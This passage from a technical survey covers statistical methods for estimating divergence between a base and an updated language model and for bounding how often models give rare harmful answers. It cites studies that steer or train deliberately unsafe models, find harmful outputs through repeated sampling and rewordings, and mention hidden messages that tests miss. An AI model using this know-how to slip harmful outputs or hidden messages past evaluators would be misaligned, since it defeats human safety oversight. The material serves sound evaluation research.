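The probability that all 10,000 samples miss the output is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or 99 per cent. Every other output has lost a millionth of its probability, so the developer then sees only ratios just below 1, and all three estimates are almost exactly zero. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the output appears in the sample, and the KL estimate is about 100 times too high and the order-2 estimate nearly seven times too high.

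Three million samples would probably reveal this output, but they would probably miss it if the update had given it a probability of only 10⁻⁹. For any number of samples n, an update can move a probability of 1/(100n) onto an output that the base model never gives. The max-divergence is then infinite, but the samples miss the output about 99 per cent of the time. Samples alone therefore can't establish an upper limit on max-divergence.

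A small experiment in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* has the same problem. It estimates the chi-squared divergence, which is e^D − 1 for an order-2 Rényi divergence of D, between two simple distributions. One gives very little probability to half of a region where the other has much of its mass. Most batches of samples from the first distribution miss that half, so the estimates fall far below the true value. Estimates of the KL divergence in the opposite direction stay close to its true value, because sampling finds the outputs that contribute most to that average.

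### What access to token probabilities adds

A developer who has both models can compute the exact probability of any answer under each model by multiplying its token probabilities. A developer who suspects a particular answer can then check its density ratio without sampling. In the example, this check would immediately show the factor of a million.

The developer can also compute exact divergences at every prefix in the samples, because each model gives a probability to every possible next token. If the update made the hidden output's first token a million times as likely, the calculation at the first step reveals the change even if no sample contains the token. But if both models give the first token a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the update changed only what follows it, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of 10,000 samples will include that prefix, and the models match at every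 other prefix.

A systematic search can find outputs that sampling misses, for example by following the tokens whose probability has grown most. If it finds an answer with a log ratio of 9 nats, the max-divergence is at least 9 nats. If it finds nothing, the max-divergence could still have any value, since no search can cover 10^1021 possible answers to one prompt, let alone all prompts. A search that follows tokens whose probability has grown would also miss the last example, because the first token's probability did not grow.

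An upper limit on max-divergence needs a mechanism that caps the ratio of an output's probability under the updated model to its probability under the reference model, such as the rejection filter CP-k. With this filter, the only unknown is the share ν of draws it accepts, which a developer can estimate by counting. If the filter uses k = 3 bits and accepts 500 of 1,000 draws, ν is at least 0.474 with 95 per cent confidence. No output is then more than 8/0.474, or about 17, times as likely under the filtered model as under the reference model. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, note that this estimate doesn't extend to models without the filter. They also found that lowering k doesn't necessarily strengthen the guarantee, because the filter then accepts fewer draws. At a threshold of 1, most of their measured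 bounds were still above 1.

### More precise estimates of KL divergence

KL divergence is easier to estimate because it is an average over the updated model's own outputs. The usual method samples answers from the updated model and averages their log ratios. The estimates are correct on average, but individual ones vary widely and can be negative, even though the true KL divergence never is.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the variation in the estimate. At each token of a sampled answer, they replace the log ratio of the chosen token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then add these up over the answer. The average stays the same because KL divergences add across tokens, and they prove that the variance never increases. The new estimate also can't be negative, and it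 needs little extra computation because the models already produce the full distributions.

They tested this on a GPT-2 model that they fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation, in nats.

| Method | 1 sample per prompt | 10 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
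| Exact divergence at each prefix | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Average log ratio with a correction term | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

The last row shows a method that many fine-tuning libraries use. It adds Q(x)/P(x) − 1, which should average zero, to each log ratio so that no term is negative. In this test, it made the estimate wrong and much noisier. Amini and colleagues attribute the error to numerical instability, but outputs missing from the samples could also explain it. Q(x)/P(x) should average 1 over the updated model's samples, but an estimate of 6.28 instead of 6.76 implies an average of only 0.52. About half of the base model's probability may therefore lie on reviews, mostly negative ones, that the updated model almost never writes.

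The more precise estimate also improved training. The researchers fine-tuned 18 models with each of the first two methods, and 76 per cent of the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence came from models trained with the exact calculation.

Measuring KL divergence more precisely doesn't make it more informative about rare harm. Even if the KL divergence for a prompt is known to be exactly 6.76 nats, the two-outcome inequality still allows an answer's probability to rise from one in a million to 54 per cent.

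### A confidence bound that needs truncated sampling

The true value could be higher than an average over samples, so the average alone is not a limit. Chen and colleagues derive a confidence bound for the constant k in the KL version of near access-freeness. They draw n outputs from the protected model, average the log ratios against each safe model and take the largest of these averages. A standard inequality then limits the error, provided no single log ratio can be extremely large.

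Language models don't meet this condition, because they can give an output an arbitrarily small probability. The researchers therefore assume top-p sampling, a common decoding rule that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, adding them until their total probability reaches p. With a vocabulary of K tokens, every kept token has a probability of at least (1 − p)/K. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and p = 0.95, this minimum is about one in a million, so a 20-token sentence has a log-probability of at least −276 nats.

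The resulting bound is loose. One of the two terms in its error limit doesn't depend on how much the samples vary, and that term alone is about 4.8 nats for 1,000 such sentences at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing it to one nat takes nearly 5,000 samples, so Chen and colleagues' remark that 100 to 1,000 samples suffice for sentences of this length seems optimistic. The term also grows in proportion to length, so sentences of 200 tokens would need nearly 50,000 samples.

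Truncation also changes which model the bound describes. If a hidden output depends on a token that top-p sampling drops, users of the truncated model are safe from it, but the bound does not cover someone who has the weights and samples without truncation. If the protected model keeps a token that the safe model's truncation drops, the KL divergence is infinite. Chen and colleagues warn that approximating the output distribution with a truncated one is problematic, because both KL divergence and max-divergence are sensitive to the tail.

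The paper's experiments estimated the constant for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on medical abstracts, without the confidence bound. The estimate grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, as one would expect when token-level divergences compound. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, lowered the estimate. A second formula in the paper, meant to reduce variance and keep the estimate positive, is wrong as printed. It subtracts P(x)/Q(x) − 1 where it should add Q(x)/P(x) − 1, so it can never give a positive value.

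### Estimating Rényi divergence by training a network

The methods so far need the probability of each sampled output. When nobody can compute these probabilities, a variational formula can still estimate a Rényi divergence from samples alone. Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*, express the divergence as the largest value that any function g of the outputs can achieve:

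D_α(P‖Q) = max over g of { α/(α − 1) × ln E_P[e^((α−1)g)] − ln E_Q[e^(αg)] }

E_P and E_Q are averages over outputs of P and Q. (Their definition divides the divergence by α, so their figures at order 2 are half of those here.) Setting g to the logarithm of the density ratio, plus any constant, gives this maximum. A developer can train a neural network as g and take the highest value it reaches.

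The formula also implies the event bound. Let g equal a constant on the set E of harmful outputs and zero elsewhere. As the constant grows, the expression approaches α/(α − 1) × ln P(E) − ln Q(E), which can't exceed D_α(P‖Q). Solving for P(E) gives the limit (e^D Q(E))^((α−1)/α). A developer who measures any event's probability under both models can therefore calculate a lower bound on the Rényi divergence.

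With a finite number of samples, the estimate can be too low if the network misses the best g or if the samples contain none of the outputs that dominate the average. It can be too high if the network learns to single out samples from P that happen not to appear among those from Q. Birrell and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples and the size of the network grow. They give examples with up to 5,000 dimensions but note that high-dimensional problems remain hard, partly because of rare events.

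For two language models whose token probabilities are available, the network adds nothing, because the developer can compute the best g directly. Finding the rare outputs remains difficult. The formula is more useful for distributions without a known density, such as the weights that result from noisy training. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to differentially private training, but only at orders between 1 and 2, because the error grows at higher orders. The bound on an event's probability is weakest at these low orders. At order 2, a divergence of one nat still allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to reach 0.16 per cent. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) uses a related formula with a two-layer network to measure how much synthetic data reveals about the data it was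 derived from.

Tests of unlearning have another problem, because two properly retrained models can also differ. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) compares samples from unlearned and retrained models using a measure of similarity between pairs of samples. With ε = 0, the test detected a difference from retraining for every approximate unlearning method examined. With ε above 0, it still flagged models retrained from scratch on the retained data with a different batch size or half as many steps. The paper therefore also tests whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This standard is more realistic but no longer limits the probability of any event.

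Another way to make the comparison practical is to use a model's outputs instead of its weights, as Hsu and colleagues describe. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between outputs is never larger than the divergence between weights, so measuring it can disprove a certificate if the value is large but can't confirm one.

### What zero harmful answers in 10,000 samples establish

A developer can estimate the probability of a harmful event directly, without searching for the largest ratio. The developer fixes a prompt, draws answers from the model and has a judge, usually another language model, label each one as harmful or not. The number of harmful answers then gives an upper limit on the probability that the model answers that prompt harmfully.

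Suppose that none of 10,000 answers is harmful. If each answer had probability p of being harmful, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Any larger p would produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3 × 10⁻⁴ is an upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence. For n answers, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that harmful answers are rarer than one in a million takes about three million answers with none harmful.

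This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2025) uses the one-sided version above. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the same data because it reserves half of the 5 per cent for errors in the other direction.

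The confidence level applies to each prompt separately. If a developer tests 300 prompts and wants all 300 limits to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, each limit rises to about 8.7 × 10⁻⁴. For graded scores, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals, Scholten and colleagues use a more general bound. With 10,000 samples, this bound can't go below 1.2 per cent, even if no sample reveals anything.

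Testing a model before and after an update gives little information about how many times more likely a rare output has become. If neither version gives a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, both probabilities are probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴, but one could still be a million times the other. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 with reasonable reliability takes about 180,000 samples from each version.

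A large increase is easier to establish. If the base model gives no harmful answers in 10,000 samples and the updated model gives 100, the base rate is at most 0.03 per cent and the new rate at least 0.84 per cent, each with 95 per cent confidence. A harmful answer has become at least 28 times as likely, so the max-divergence is at least 3.3 nats.

### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

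Many safety tests record only one answer to each prompt, often the greedy one, produced by always picking the most likely next token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such tests miss. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they drew 10,000 answers at the standard temperature of 1 and scored them with the benchmark's judge. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

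| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers is harmful. Rare harmful answers still matter when many people use a model. If one answer in a million is harmful and the model answers a million requests a day, it gives one harmful answer a day on average.

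Judge errors could inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that always refuses would seem to answer 63 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once. However, Olmo-3-7B gave a flagged answer to only 17.9 per cent of requests. If the judge errs equally often on all models, its errors can explain flagged answers to at most that share of requests for the other models, so most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is probably real.

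### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often and then corrects for the difference. If S is the unsafe model and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate for the tested model P is the average of

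h(x) × P(x)/S(x)

over samples from S. Suppose P gives a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁴, and S gives the same harmful answers, in the same proportions, 20 per cent of the time. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples are harmful, and their total weight divided by 500 is 10⁻⁴. Drawing 500 samples from P itself would most likely produce no harmful answer at all.

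The precision of this method depends on a Rényi divergence. Let P_E be the distribution of P's harmful answers alone. With n samples, the variance of the estimate relative to its squared true value is

(e^(D₂(P_E‖S)) − 1)/n

In the example, D₂ is ln 5, and 500 samples give a standard error of about 9 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million samples, 2,500 times as many, for the same precision.

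The researchers report a saving of 10 to 20 times, so their unsafe models are far from this ideal. They make these models by steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations equal to the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless examples. Strong steering makes harmful answers common but changes their wording, so the ratios P(x)/S(x) vary enormously over a long answer. One remedy is to steer only the first few tokens and let the tested model write the rest, because the ratio then depends only on those few tokens. Another is to mix the two models' next-token probabilities. The researchers chose the steering strength, the switching point and the mixture using a tenth of the requests.

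Estimates from 1,000 samples of the steered model per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This comparison left out all requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so it does not test estimates below about 10⁻⁴. The estimate can also be too low without warning if the tested model can give a kind of harmful answer that the steered model almost never gives, because the samples will miss it.

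If fine-tuning has made harmful answers common, the developer can estimate how rare they were under the base model Q by sampling from the updated model P and weighting each sample by Q(x)/P(x).

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, from September 2026, trains the unsafe model instead of steering it. Training adjusts the weights to make the event more common, while a KL penalty keeps the model from concentrating on a few ways of producing it. The method needs only a training signal that rises as the event gets closer, not examples of the event. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates for such events were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

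These events were much simpler than harmful answers. Most were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a text of up to 50 tokens, and others depended on a profanity classifier's score. The researchers chose them because they could check the results. For the appearance of a token, the models' next-token probabilities give an accurate reference value even when no sample contains the token. Ordinary sampling would need about 10^11 samples to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10 per cent. No comparable reference exists for a judge's verdict on a whole answer, so the method's accuracy on rare harmful answers remains unverified.

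### Lower limits that are certain

Nazeri and colleagues prove lower limits on the probability of harm that hold with certainty rather than with 95 per cent confidence. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. If the judge labels the beginning of an answer as harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the full probability of that beginning is added to the limit. Finding three separate harmful beginnings with probabilities of 1, 4 and 5 in a billion would prove that the model gives a harmful answer with a probability of at least 10 in a billion.

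The search steers the model toward harmful text, much as Angell and colleagues do. A poor steering vector weakens the limit but can't invalidate it. The limit still depends on the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong for unfinished answers, and on the rule that an answer with a harmful beginning can't become harmless later.

This method can show that an update has made a model worse in cases where sampling finds no harmful answers. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompt at two temperatures. They found four harmful answers at temperature 1 and none at 0.7, so the Clopper–Pearson lower limit at 0.7 was zero. But a search for harmful answers, like a search for the largest density ratio, can't show that a model is safe.

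### How far results carry over to other prompts

A small change in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another language model, Grok-3, to write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. They estimate that Phi-4 answers one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million samples, but gives a harmful answer to one of its rewordings 19 per cent of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst rewording of the same request raised the estimate from about one in eight million to 28 per cent. Ordinary sampling can check the estimates for these rewordings, but the estimates for the original wording are too small to check this way.

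The researchers therefore also estimate the risk over a whole population of prompts. If a share F of prompts have a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F^n. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds t, a batch of 1,000 prompts has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. The researchers measured F on 30 per cent of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70 per cent. The split was random, so most prompts in the second group were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the first. The test doesn't show that the prediction would hold for new subjects or for people who search for a prompt that produces harmful output.

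### Unlearning under repeated sampling

Greedy answers can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. The knowledge seemed to be gone when the model answered greedily. But when they sampled repeatedly, the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. The samples did contain correct answers, though an upper limit doesn't prove that the model leaks that often.

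They also drew 1,024 answers to one question about an invented author in the TOFU benchmark. Unlearning methods whose greedy answers overlapped equally with the correct answer differed widely in how much their sampled answers overlapped with it.

The remedy adds a term to the unlearning loss that makes the model more certain of its answers to questions about the forget set. A rule then switches to greedy decoding when the model is confident. On TOFU, this cut the standard deviation of the overlap from 0.06 for NPO, the method it builds on, to 0.00. The average overlap barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.20. The model therefore gives nearly the same answer every time, which prevents an occasional sample from revealing the facts but does not show that the facts are gone from the weights. A model retrained without the facts would normally give varied guesses, so the remedy may also increase the divergence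 from that retrained model.

### When a divergence bound adds something to testing

A direct estimate covers only the event the developer has specified, the prompts they have tested and the outputs the judge classifies as harmful. However many such tests the developer ran, they would miss a message hidden in an ordinary-looking answer. A max-divergence bound would limit how much the update could raise the probability of any output, including that one, but developers can rarely obtain such a bound without a filter or decoding rule that enforces it.

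For a named event on a tested prompt, a valid divergence bound may be less informative than more samples from the updated model. If the event had a one-in-a-million probability before the update, a KL divergence of one nat limits its new probability to 9.5 per cent. Drawing 30 answers from the updated model and finding none harmful gives the same limit at 95 per cent confidence. A max-divergence bound of one nat, combined with a base rate estimated from 10,000 harmless samples from the original model, limits the new probability to 8 × 10⁻⁴. Drawing 10,000 harmless samples from the updated model gives a tighter limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

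A max-divergence bound saves work when the developer knows the base model's rate of harmful answers much more precisely than the updated model's. If three million samples without a harmful answer have shown that the base model gives one at most once in a million, a bound of one nat limits the rate after any later update to 2.7 in a million, without new tests. Establishing that same limit by testing each update would take about 1.1 million samples per prompt.
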